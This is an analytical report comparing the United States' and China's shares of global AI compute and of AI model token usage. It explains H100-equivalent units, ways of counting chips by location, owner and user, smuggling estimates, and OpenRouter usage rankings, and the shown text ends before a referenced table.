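# China's share of global AI compute and of AI usage, and what the gap means for the US–China race

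## What are AI compute and AI usage, and how are they related?

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. AI usage is the amount of work that people and programs give those models, and companies usually measure it in tokens, small units of text that are often shorter than a word. Analysts use both to judge how a country is doing in AI, but the two measures currently give opposite results for the United States and China.

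The United States has far more AI compute than China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data from a research organisation that tracks the industry, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The most cited public measure of AI usage comes from OpenRouter, a US platform that passes developers' requests to many different models and publishes token counts for each. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, added up the tokens processed by the platform's ten most-used models in the week of 23–29 November 2026. The Chinese models processed about 166 trillion and the American ones about 18 trillion. Demand for Chinese models also comes from outside China. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-July they accounted for 58% of the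 tokens that American firms processed on OpenRouter.

Both sets of figures can be right, because they measure different things and use different rules for what counts as Chinese. Epoch AI's shares go by where the chips went, while Liu's totals go by who made the model. The two rules are easy to confuse. In the commentary *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen (2026) observe that people who hear of Chinese models gaining users generally assume that those models run on Chinese chips, which is often not the case.

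### What AI chips do

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies and adds those numbers billions of times, and most of these operations can run at the same time. AI chips are designed to do a huge number of simple operations at once, while an ordinary processor does a few complicated ones. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) lists Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper series, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples. The best-known Chinese equivalent is Huawei's Ascend. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of very fast memory beside the processor, holds the parameters while the chip works on them. Data centres link thousands of these chips.

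Training sets the model's parameters. Software runs text through the model, checks how well the model predicted each next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the chips have to exchange results constantly because they are all working on one model.

Before a developer commits to a run like that, its researchers test ideas on smaller models, and many of the attempts fail. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between research and training and serving its users. In 2024, most of the research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Developing a model therefore takes more compute, perhaps far more, than its final training run uses.

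Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Each request uses a tiny fraction of the compute that training took, but a popular model receives a great many requests. The maker pays for a training run once, while whoever hosts the model pays for inference on every request. The host may be a different company in a different country.

### Counting chips in H100-equivalents

Chips vary too much in power for a simple head count to mean anything, so analysts convert them to a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), after Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI calculates it like this:

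H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. "8-bit" refers to the number of bits the chip uses to represent each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. For chips that do not support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses their 16-bit performance. The B300-equivalent (B300e) is calculated the same way, but with Nvidia's newer, faster B300 as the reference chip. The same stock of chips is therefore a smaller number in B300e than in H100e, so comparing figures in the two units requires converting one of them first.

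Both units rely on the maximum arithmetic speed listed in a chip's specifications, which is a weakness because something other than arithmetic often limits the chip's performance.

Memory often limits how fast a chip can run a model, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to write each new token. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a reference page from a chip research firm, lists memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100 and 4.8 for its successor, the H200. If a model needs 40 gigabytes of parameters for every token, the H100 can make at most about 84 passes through it each second, and the H200 at most 120. A host can answer many users in one pass, which makes arithmetic speed matter more, but the H200 still has the advantage, with 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80. Each chip nonetheless counts as one H100e, because their peak 8-bit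 arithmetic speed is the same.

This matters for China in particular because of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market with slow arithmetic but high memory bandwidth. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, counts an H20 as only about 0.15 H100e but rates it as arguably better than an H100 at inference. As far as the H20 is concerned, China's H100e total therefore understates how many requests its chips can answer.

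Other omissions have the opposite effect and can make chips look more capable than they are. A large model spreads across many chips, and if the connections between them are slow, the processors sit idle. Nvidia's H800, another chip for the Chinese market, had roughly the same arithmetic speed as an H100 but slower connections, and ChinaTalk still counts it as a full H100e. Software matters too. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *InferenceMAX*, treat hardware and software as the two main determinants of inference performance, and they note that software keeps improving on unchanged chips. A chip with immature software may never get near its rated speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) warns that the rated figures for Huawei's chips may not match their real-world performance.

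Estimates of compute growth depend on the measure used. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that measure, the capacity to serve AI agents (programs that call a model many times to finish a task) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. H100e is still the common unit for national totals. It is good enough to establish that one country has several times the compute of another, but much less useful for working out how many tokens either could serve.

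### Tokens, open-weight models and inference providers

A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, such as a short word, part of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. Usage figures are given in tokens because providers count and bill by them.

The amount of work a token represents varies. Model families split text differently, so the same page can take more tokens in one than in another. Input tokens, which go into a model, are also cheaper than output tokens, which it produces, and they are cheaper still when cached, meaning the provider has saved the results of processing them earlier. In OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), the average output token costs the customer 28 times as much as a cached input token, and the average uncached input token costs nearly 8 times as much as a cached one. Prices are only a rough proxy for compute, but with gaps this large, it is unsafe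 to assume that twice the tokens means twice the compute.

Compute is a stock, like the number of lorries in a country, while tokens are a flow, like the tonnes of goods those lorries deliver in a week. Chips that are idle or being used for training or experiments count towards compute but add nothing to usage figures, because they aren't serving customers.

Usage is least tied to national compute when a model is open-weight, meaning that its maker publishes the trained parameters (the "weights") and anyone with suitable chips can download and run it. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models lead OpenRouter's ranking, publishes its weights. A closed model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude runs only on capacity that its maker controls or through a cloud company with which the maker has an agreement.

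Open weights have created a business for inference providers, companies that run models, often ones made by other firms, and sell access to them. Bresnick and his co-authors name Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks as US providers that serve Chinese models on US chips. They also count at least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon's cloud, that offer DeepSeek's latest model. OpenRouter connects developers to such providers. A developer who connects to it once can reach dozens of labs' models, and can often choose between several providers of the same one.

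The maker of an open-weight model can still earn money when other companies run it. Moonshot AI, another Chinese lab, requires companies to negotiate with it if they serve its Kimi K3 model and make more than $20 million in annual sales. So usage on chips outside China can bring money to China.

### Three ways to assign compute to a country

Suppose an American cloud company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents all of it to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. This compute could reasonably count as American because of who owns it, Malaysian because of where it is, or Chinese because of who uses it.

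It is Malaysian by location. Compute counted by location is called *installed compute*. The 72% and 10% at the start measure installed compute, since Epoch AI derives them from customs records and domestic production. Location determines which country's power grid supplies the chips and which country's authorities can inspect or seize them.

Epoch AI's Chip Owners explorer counts compute by ownership, so it credits rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out. A chip that a Chinese company rents from an American cloud company therefore counts as American. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so they own almost nothing by this count, even though they have access to plenty of chips. Epoch AI explains that "China" in this dataset means companies based in mainland China, not the Chinese government, and excludes whatever those companies rent from foreign clouds.

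*Accessible compute* is compute counted by the home country of whoever uses it, so chips abroad count as Chinese when a Chinese company uses them. ChinaTalk estimates something close to this by adding the chips inside China to the chips abroad that Chinese companies can reach over a network, which is called remote access. Accessible compute is probably the most informative count for judging what Chinese labs can build, but it is also the hardest to make. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves firms headquartered in China, and none would answer. Countries' totals can also overlap, because American customers could rent some of the same foreign capacity.

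A model's origin is separate from all of these. If ByteDance trains a model in the Malaysian data centre, the model is Chinese wherever it later runs. If ByteDance publishes the weights, a hospital in Brazil can use this Chinese model on chips owned by an American inference provider.

### "Usage of Chinese models" and "usage in China"

Usage figures have the same ambiguity. They can count tokens by who made the model ("usage of Chinese models") or by where the user is ("usage by people in China"). The two overlap only partly, as the American firms in the Fortune figure show. OpenRouter's ranking measures the first. According to *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, from a newsletter of the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics (SUFE), many users of Chinese models on OpenRouter are developers outside China.

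Most AI usage inside China does not go through OpenRouter. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) lists what OpenRouter's count excludes: model makers' own services for developers, cloud platforms, models that companies run on their own premises, and consumer apps and websites. The Chinese total on OpenRouter may therefore rise without adding any load to chips in China, while a surge in domestic use of Chinese apps may load those chips heavily without changing the ranking.

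### One request, traced

A software developer in Ohio wants help with a bug. She sends 10,000 tokens of code through OpenRouter to a DeepSeek model. OpenRouter passes the request to a US inference provider, which runs the model on Nvidia chips in a US data centre and sends back a 500-token answer.

OpenRouter adds 10,500 tokens to DeepSeek's total, and anyone who sorts the ranking by nationality adds them to China's, even though no chip in China did any of the work. The chips used already counted as American installed compute before the developer sent the request. They also count as American when compute is sorted by owner, whether the provider owns them or rents them from an American cloud company, and when accessible compute is measured, because the company using them is the provider, not DeepSeek.

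The table compares this request with two others. In the first, the same developer's request goes to servers that DeepSeek owns in China. In the second, a student in Shanghai asks ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, a question, and Doubao answers it on chips that ByteDance owns in China.

| | Ohio developer, DeepSeek model, US provider | Ohio developer, DeepSeek model, DeepSeek's own servers | Shanghai student, Doubao app |
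|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips sit | United States | China | China |
| Who owns the chips | United States | China | China |
| Who runs the model on them | United States | China | China |
| Who made the model | China | China | China |
| Who is asking | United States | United States | China |
| OpenRouter's ranking | Chinese model | Chinese model | Not in the count |

OpenRouter's ranking treats the first two requests identically, although one of them used Chinese compute and the other did not.

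The table does not cover training, where Chinese compute still matters. DeepSeek had to train its model on chips it owned or rented before anyone in Ohio could use it. Once the weights are public, whoever hosts the model must supply the chips for each further request. Use of a DeepSeek model through American providers could grow tenfold without DeepSeek adding any chips.

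## How much of the world's AI compute does China have?

At the end of 2025, China probably had 8 or 9% of the world's AI compute. The lowest credible figure is a little over 5%, which leaves out smuggled chips. The highest is about 13%, which assumes that smugglers brought in more compute than China bought legally and made at home. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The American share is above 70% and rising.

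Nobody directly measures China's share of the world's AI compute, so researchers estimate it from chipmakers' accounts, customs records and lists of known data centres. Because each source misses something different, published figures range from 5% to 39%, though the 39% figure measures something else.

### What Chinese companies own

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years.

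Epoch AI explains its method in the *AI Chip Owners explorer*. It first estimates how many chips of each model have shipped, using chipmakers' reported revenue and analysts' and journalists' reports on prices and large orders. It then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news of major purchases. Because many of these inputs are uncertain, Epoch runs the calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges and publishes the median.

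Export controls make China's AI compute easier to estimate than that of most buyers. Nvidia and AMD designed some chips, such as the H800, H20 and MI308X, to stay within the US limits, and the vast majority of those went to Chinese companies, as did the vast majority of Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI adds these chips together to get its total for China.

That total excludes smuggled chips and compute rented offshore. It also covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei hardware, so it leaves out smaller Chinese makers such as Cambricon. All three omissions make China's share look smaller than it is.

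Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 probably also include some chips that were not yet in use. Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the chips can then take weeks or months to reach a data centre and start work. This affects the figures for every country, but the fastest-growing buyers would have had the most chips not yet installed.

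The estimate of China's share is more reliable than the chip counts behind it. If Epoch AI has overestimated Nvidia's total output, it has overestimated both American and Chinese holdings, so the error in the ratio between them is much smaller.

By this count, all of China owned less AI compute than any one of the top American hyperscalers, the companies that build the largest data centres. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71%, about 13 times as much as all Chinese companies combined.

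### What sits inside China

Epoch AI released a different count on 27 October 2026 that puts China's share about twice as high. Its chip imports explorer uses customs records and estimates of domestic production to work out where chips ended up. The figures of 72% for the United States and about 10% for China since 2022 come from this explorer.

Customs records are useful here because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, in which a factory mounts the processor and its memory together. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), an article from the Taiwanese business outlet 商傳媒, describes this as the basis of the method. Almost every such chip used outside Taiwan has to cross a border at least once, which requires a customs filing.

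According to the article, the United States also took 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, and China has about 18% of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's own summary of the release mentions neither figure. Both need some caution because 何 is the only source for them, and the article wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington. But they are plausible. If China has 18% of the chips and 10% of the compute, its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere, as one would expect after years of buying slowed-down chips and making less advanced ones.

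The 78% also implies that the American share has grown. Sales have increased so fast that the first half of 2026 would account for somewhat more than a third of all AI compute sold through June. For its overall share to be 72%, the United States must have had about 68 or 69% of the compute sold before 2026.

A count by location gives China 10% of the world's AI compute, while a count by owner gives it 5%. Smuggling probably explains part of the gap. The count by location includes chips that left a trace on the way into China, whether or not the sale was legal, and some smuggled servers do leave one. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers that mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, which the count by owner would have missed.

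Customs forms give only a category of goods and a value, which is not enough to identify the chip inside a server, so analysts have to make assumptions about it. Chips don't appear in customs data if smugglers lie to customs at both ends.

### The 75% and 15% split

Figures from May 2025, now out of date, gave the United States 75% of AI compute and China 15%. They come from Epoch AI's dataset of GPU clusters, which are large groups of AI chips that work together at one site. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes.) The dataset did not cover all AI compute.

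Researchers built the dataset from clusters that they could identify from public evidence. The website *US vs China* says the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the combined performance of the world's clusters. The sample is very unlikely to be representative, so the national shares it gives may be wrong. American companies announce their largest data centres to investors, while Chinese companies have reasons to say little about theirs, especially if the chips inside are restricted.

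The Federal Reserve (2026) charted the same dataset and cautioned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and information about China's computing infrastructure is scarce. It left China out of a companion chart of planned clusters.

The sample also gives inconsistent ratios. *US vs China* uses the sample to get figures of 850,000 H100e for the United States and 110,000 for China in March 2025, a ratio of nearly 8 to 1. The 75% and 15% shares from two months later give a ratio of 5 to 1. The real balance can't have moved that much in two months, so the difference must come from which clusters each calculation included.

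The 15% is therefore a poor starting point for a trend. China's share has probably fallen, but the difference between the 15% and the 10% from October 2026, a drop of a third in 17 months, is not a reliable measure of how much.

### Projections for the end of 2026

The most detailed recent estimates come from Pilz and Khan (2026), in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, a study for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They project that at the end of 2026 the United States will have about 11 times as much installed compute as China (counted by location) and 8.1 times as much accessible compute (counted by user).

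Most of the difference is presumably compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. If the American total is the same in both counts, China's accessible compute would be about 36% larger than its installed compute (11 ÷ 8.1 ≈ 1.36), and about 26% of the compute Chinese companies use would be abroad. The assumption is crude, since American companies also use chips abroad, but the result is close to a figure from a separate source. Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese companies got up to a quarter of their compute through remote access to Nvidia chips abroad.

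If the US has between 72 and 78% of the world's installed compute, a US-to-China ratio of 11 to 1 gives China 6.5 to 7%. Calculating China's share from the ratio alone would give 8%, which is too high because it leaves out the compute in other countries.

That is clearly below the 10% in Epoch AI's imports explorer, which works out at about 7 to 1. The later date explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Compute sold in the second half of 2026 will be a little over a third of the world's stock at the end of the year. For China's share to fall from 10% in the middle of the year to under 7% at the end, China would have to receive only 1 or 2% of that new compute. Chinese factories alone should supply more than that. So Pilz and Khan appear to put China's existing stock lower than Epoch AI does, perhaps because they assume less smuggling or count less compute from Chinese-made chips.

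Other writers use rounder numbers, most of them near this range. Parrack (2026) uses an American compute advantage of 9 to 1 in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought. Dan Wang puts it at roughly 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay for the Hoover Institution.

*Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses 5 to 1, the lowest of these ratios. The group bases its comparison on spending. Chinese companies reportedly spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and the group tentatively estimates that sanctions make compute about 60% more expensive for them. Together, these figures imply that American companies bought about 6.4 times as much compute that year (4 × 1.6), a little more than the group's own ratio. This calculation barely depends on counting chips, so a large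 error in the chip counts would probably have made the two methods disagree more than they do.

### Companies rather than countries

Each AI developer has only part of its country's compute. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent compute to thousands of customers. Google and Meta also use a lot of compute to choose advertisements and recommend posts, and Epoch AI says it is quite unclear how their compute is divided between such products, their own AI labs and cloud customers. A country's lead in chips could therefore be larger than its lead in the compute its AI labs use.

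Pilz and Khan compare the five largest AI developers in each country. They estimate that the American five will have 10 times as much compute as the Chinese five at the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that the true ratio is between 6 and 18. That is close to the national ratios, so China doesn't seem to be making up for its small total by concentrating compute in its best labs.

The evidence doesn't yet show whether the US lead in compute is closer to 6 to 1 or 18 to 1. At 6 to 1, a Chinese lab could repeat an American experiment at a sixth of the size, or wait six times as long for the same result. At 18 to 1, it would have to give up many experiments entirely.

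The compute gap between two labs can be much smaller than the national gap. Parrack assumes that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, though the national ratio in the same essay is 9 to 1. The national lead is larger partly because the United States has more large developers.

If Pilz and Khan compare the same ten developers by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed, the ratio drops from 10:1 to 6.2:1. This can happen because a chip like the H20 is worth only about 0.15 H100e but reads its memory faster than an H100. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the US ban on it in 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts these as about 220,000 H100e, which works out to roughly 1.5 million chips. Measured by bandwidth, they would count as more than 1.5 million H100s, about seven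 times their weight in the usual statistics.

The American lead is probably larger in developing new models than in running existing ones, because bandwidth matters more for serving users than for training.

### Why Chinese official figures are so much higher

Some sources also put China's share at 39%, a figure they attribute to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry. That can't be a share of the same total that Epoch AI counts, because the five largest American hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the two shares add up to 110%.

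Much of the difference arises because *suanli*, the Chinese word for "computing power", covers more than AI compute. CAICT's statistics divide it into general-purpose computing on ordinary servers, "intelligent" computing on AI servers, and supercomputing for science and engineering. Ordinary servers run websites, payment systems and government databases, but are of little use for training a large language model. China, with a billion internet users, has a vast number of them, and the US controls on AI chips do not stop it from buying more.

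Compute totals also depend on the numerical precision at which they are measured. Official totals are usually in exaflops, or billions of billions of operations per second, but the number of operations a chip can do per second depends on how many bits each number has. An H100 is about thirty times faster in 8-bit arithmetic than in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Measuring all machines at 32-bit precision therefore hides most of the advantage of AI chips over ordinary processors and raises the ranking of a country with many ordinary servers.

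For the 39% to be right for AI chips, Western estimates would have to be missing most of what China has, which is very hard to believe. With about 22 million H100e in the world at the end of 2025, 39% would be 8.6 million. China's legal purchases and domestic production come to about 1.2 million, and the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling is 1.6 million. Another 5.8 million H100e, more than Google owns, would have to be in China without appearing in Nvidia's sales, in customs data or in estimates of Huawei's output.

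The official statistics can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how China compares with the United States in AI. They are better suited to judging whether the country has enough computing capacity for its whole economy.

### Making the estimates agree

Smuggling accounts for most of the distance between 5% and 10%, and three numbers from Epoch AI are enough to show it.

Publicly alleged cases of smuggling add up to nearly 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI says this equals a quarter of the compute that China imported legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic total of about 1.2 million H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling, including undetected cases, is 660,000 H100e, or roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a world total of about 22 million.

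Legal and domestic chips alone give China 1.2 ÷ 22, or about 5.5%, of the world total, which matches the "just over 5%" in the count by owner. Smuggled chips raise its share to (1.2 + 0.66) ÷ 22, or about 8.5%. The world total stays the same because it already includes the smuggled chips, which Nvidia had sold before they were moved to China.

The table repeats the calculation for both ends of Epoch AI's 90% range for smuggling.

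| Smuggled compute by the end of 2025 | China's total, in H100e | China's share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 5.5% |
| 290,000 (low end) | 1.5 million | 6.8% |
| 660,000 (median) | 1.9 million | 8.5% |
| 1.6 million (high end) | 2.8 million | 12.7% |

The world total is uncertain. "Roughly 3%" could mean anything from 2.5 to 3.5%, which would put the world's stock between 19 and 26 million H100e and the central estimate of China's share between 7 and 10%. Google's 5 million H100e are a quarter of the total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a lower figure in early January, but that figure was a minimum ("exceeds 15 million"). It also probably left out the final months of 2025, which matters because, at this growth rate, a single quarter adds about a fifth of all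 the compute ever sold.

Chinese companies also rent compute abroad, which the Wall Street Journal reported makes up "as much as a quarter" of their total. If the share is a full quarter, the 1.9 million H100e inside China is the other three quarters, and Chinese companies have access to about 2.5 million H100e, or 11% of the world's total. Since a quarter is the upper end of the Journal's figure, 11% is nearer to an upper estimate than a central one.

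Some evidence suggests that smuggling was larger than Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Epoch AI's January count implies about 1.5 million H100e per gigawatt, so this could be more than 2 million H100e, or about half that if the gigawatts include cooling and other overheads. Even the lower number is well above Epoch AI's median. But the article appeared in December 2026, a year after the period Epoch AI covered, and by then the world's stock had grown to perhaps 55 million H100e. Smuggled chips would be 2 to 4% of that, about the same share as before.

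ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute also spans a very wide range. ChinaTalk argues that the US government should make cloud companies identify their customers, because otherwise the government cannot know how much compute China is using.

### The likely range, and where it is heading

A Chinese share of 7 to 10% of the world's installed AI compute at the end of 2025 fits the most evidence. The 5% figure is sound for what it covers but too low for China's total, because there is little serious doubt that large numbers of smuggled chips reached the country. A share above 13% would require more smuggling than the top of Epoch AI's range. China's share of accessible compute was probably one or two percentage points higher than its share of installed compute.

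Epoch AI found that Chinese companies own a shrinking share of the world's AI compute, while the share owned by the five American hyperscalers rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

China's compute is still growing. If the world's stock reaches about 55 million H100e at the end of 2026 and Pilz and Khan are right about the 11 to 1 ratio, China will have around 3.7 million, twice as much as a year earlier. But its share will have fallen from about 8.5% to just under 7%. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a country that only doubles its stock falls behind. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100e of them, slightly more than the central estimate for China's entire stock at the end of 2025.

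One large shipment could slow the decline. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Beijing had let some H200s in but had not approved large-scale imports. Since an H200 counts as one H100e, the whole stockpile would add about one percentage point to China's share at the end of 2026.

In November 2026 the US government moved to stop Chinese companies from remotely using restricted chips in third countries. If the new rule holds, China's accessible compute will shrink towards its installed compute, and the ratio by user will rise from about 8 to 1 towards 11 to 1. The ratio could rise further because American companies struggling to build data centres at home could end up with the chips that Chinese companies have to give up, according to the Journal, as quoted by Political Wire.

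## How much of the world's AI usage goes to Chinese models?

There is no reliable figure for Chinese models' share of AI usage worldwide. On OpenRouter, they account for most of the tokens, about half of the requests and roughly a quarter of the spending, but OpenRouter handles only a small part of global usage. Most of the rest goes through companies that publish little about it.

Counting all models on OpenRouter, the Chinese lead over American models in usage was probably between 2 to 1 and 3.5 to 1 in late November 2026. Newspapers have recently reported leads of 6 to 1 or 9 to 1, but those ratios cover only the nine or ten most-used models.

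### How OpenRouter counts

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes OpenRouter as a platform with more than 300 models and millions of users. More than half of the usage came from outside the United States, based on customers' billing locations. A multinational that pays for all its offices from one country would appear only in that country.

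OpenRouter ranks models by the sum of their input and output tokens, leaving out requests that customers keep private. It ranks each version of a model separately, so a model's free and paid versions can take two places. The main chart names the nine most-used models and groups the rest as "Others". A second chart shows each developer's share of requests, regardless of their length. Neither chart measures how many people use a model or how much they spend.

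Aubakirova and her co-authors say OpenRouter is representative because of its global scale and diversity. The company is more careful in its 2026 report, where it concedes that the platform "isn't the whole market". That caution is justified, because even a very large sample is a poor guide to the market if it misses certain kinds of customers.

### The rise since 2024

Aubakirova and colleagues found that Chinese open-weight models accounted for as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens on OpenRouter in late 2024. Over the following year, their share averaged 13% and came close to 30% in some weeks. Closed models from other countries still averaged 70%.

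In late November 2025, MiniMax M2 was the only Chinese model among the top nine, according to Yicai Global. Three months later, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that Chinese models had overtaken American ones for the first time. MiniMax's newer M2.5 processed about 1.7 trillion tokens a week, while the leading American model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, processed just under 1 trillion.

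That first lead was fragile. *中国AI大模型调用量连续两周超越美国！神秘模型Hunter Alpha上榜* (宋, 2026) reports 4.69 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 3.29 trillion for American ones in the week of 9–15 March. A free version of StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash supplied 1.34 trillion of the Chinese total, and without it the two countries would have been almost level.

Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) gives a better picture of the change up to spring 2026 because it sorts tokens by developer instead of by individual model, and so misses fewer of them. Chinese labs' share of tokens rose from 15% in April 2025 to 52% in April 2026. The American companies in the same data total about 37%, so Chinese labs lead by about 1.4 to 1.

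Chinese models have led continuously since the week of 27 April 2026, around the time DeepSeek released V4 Flash. DeepSeek has driven much of the growth since. Its share of open-weight tokens had dropped to 17% in March but reached 65% by November, according to ifanr's *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户* (2026), an article on OpenRouter's annual report.

The latest full week for which the press has published national totals is 30 November to 6 December. 央广网's *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026), on China National Radio's website, gives OpenRouter's total as 235 trillion tokens. The seven Chinese models in the top ten processed 135.4 trillion, or 57.6% of the total, and the three American models processed 21.3 trillion, or 9%. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017 processed 85.9 trillion, more than the other nine combined.

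The Chinese lead was 6.4 to 1, down from 9 to 1 the week before. A day later it was 5.7 to 1, when Chinese models in the top ten of OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* totalled about 125 trillion tokens for the seven days to 7 December and American ones 22 trillion.

### Testing the October figures

AI models worldwide processed 172 trillion tokens in the week of 5–11 October 2026, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. It attributed 86.74 trillion of these to Chinese models and 18.97 trillion to American ones. It did not attribute the remaining 66 trillion, or 39% of the total, to any country.

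Models from other countries are used too little to fill that gap. Of the nine largest developers named on OpenRouter in late October, only the French company Mistral was from outside the US and China, and it received 2% of requests.

The growth rates are also inconsistent. Chinese usage supposedly rose by 51% in a week, while the platform's total rose by only 3.6%. At those rates, Chinese models would have gained about 29 trillion tokens and American ones about 3 trillion, while the total grew by only 6 trillion. Usage of all other models would have had to fall by 26 trillion tokens, or 28%, in the same week.

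The national totals include only the top nine models, which explains both puzzles. Chu gives figures for the top five models, all Chinese, which add up to 81.82 trillion. The remaining 4.92 trillion of the Chinese total would fit one more Chinese model in ninth place, just below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which came eighth with 5.02 trillion. Subtracting Claude from the American total leaves 13.95 trillion for sixth and seventh place, about 7 trillion each, which also fits the ranking.

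Other reports confirm that the country totals cover only the most popular models. Yicai Global's article on the week to 22 November adds up six Chinese and three American models from the top nine. The original counts come from the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, where 宋 (2026), in *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%*, specifies that they cover models "on the list" (上榜). Chu's English article omits those words, so its figures for nine popular models read as totals for the two countries. By the end of November the press was counting ten models instead of nine, which adds a few trillion tokens but still leaves out the less popular models.

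Most of the unassigned 39% must therefore be Chinese and American usage of less popular models. This also explains how the Chinese total could grow so much faster than the platform. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash gained about 15 trillion tokens that week, two and a half times OpenRouter's total growth, so much of its new traffic must have replaced traffic to other models. Some of those were probably older DeepSeek versions outside the top nine. When a customer switches from one of them to V4.1 Flash, the Chinese total rises even though China's true share stays the same.

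A model of unknown origin may account for part of the unassigned remainder. Developers sometimes test a model on OpenRouter under a code name, and OpenRouter then lists its author only as "stealth". One such model, Space Bunny Alpha, processed 46.9 trillion tokens in the 30 days to late October, the third-highest total of any model. But based on the October figures, it could not have been among that week's top nine, and by late October it was outside the top ten. Most of its traffic probably came just before 5 October, and a sudden drop would have shrunk the unassigned remainder.

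Anonymous models can turn out to be Chinese. According to a headline alongside TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026), Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, identified the anonymous Ox Alpha as its own GLM-5.3-Flash. The national counts appear to leave out anonymous models until someone claims them. In March, for example, Hunter Alpha ranked seventh with 0.67 trillion tokens, but subtracting the three largest Chinese models from the Chinese total left only 0.56 trillion, too little to include Hunter Alpha.

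Counting so few models also makes the totals volatile, because a model's tokens are included only while it is on the list. The American total fell by 26% in the last full week of June, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped off the list. It more than doubled in the first full week of August, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026). In early November it fell by 32% while the platform as a whole grew by 8%, according to DoNews' *全球AI大模型周调用量榜单出炉* (2026). Real demand for American models probably didn't change that much.

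The table also includes one week of data from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Percentages are shares of all tokens on OpenRouter.

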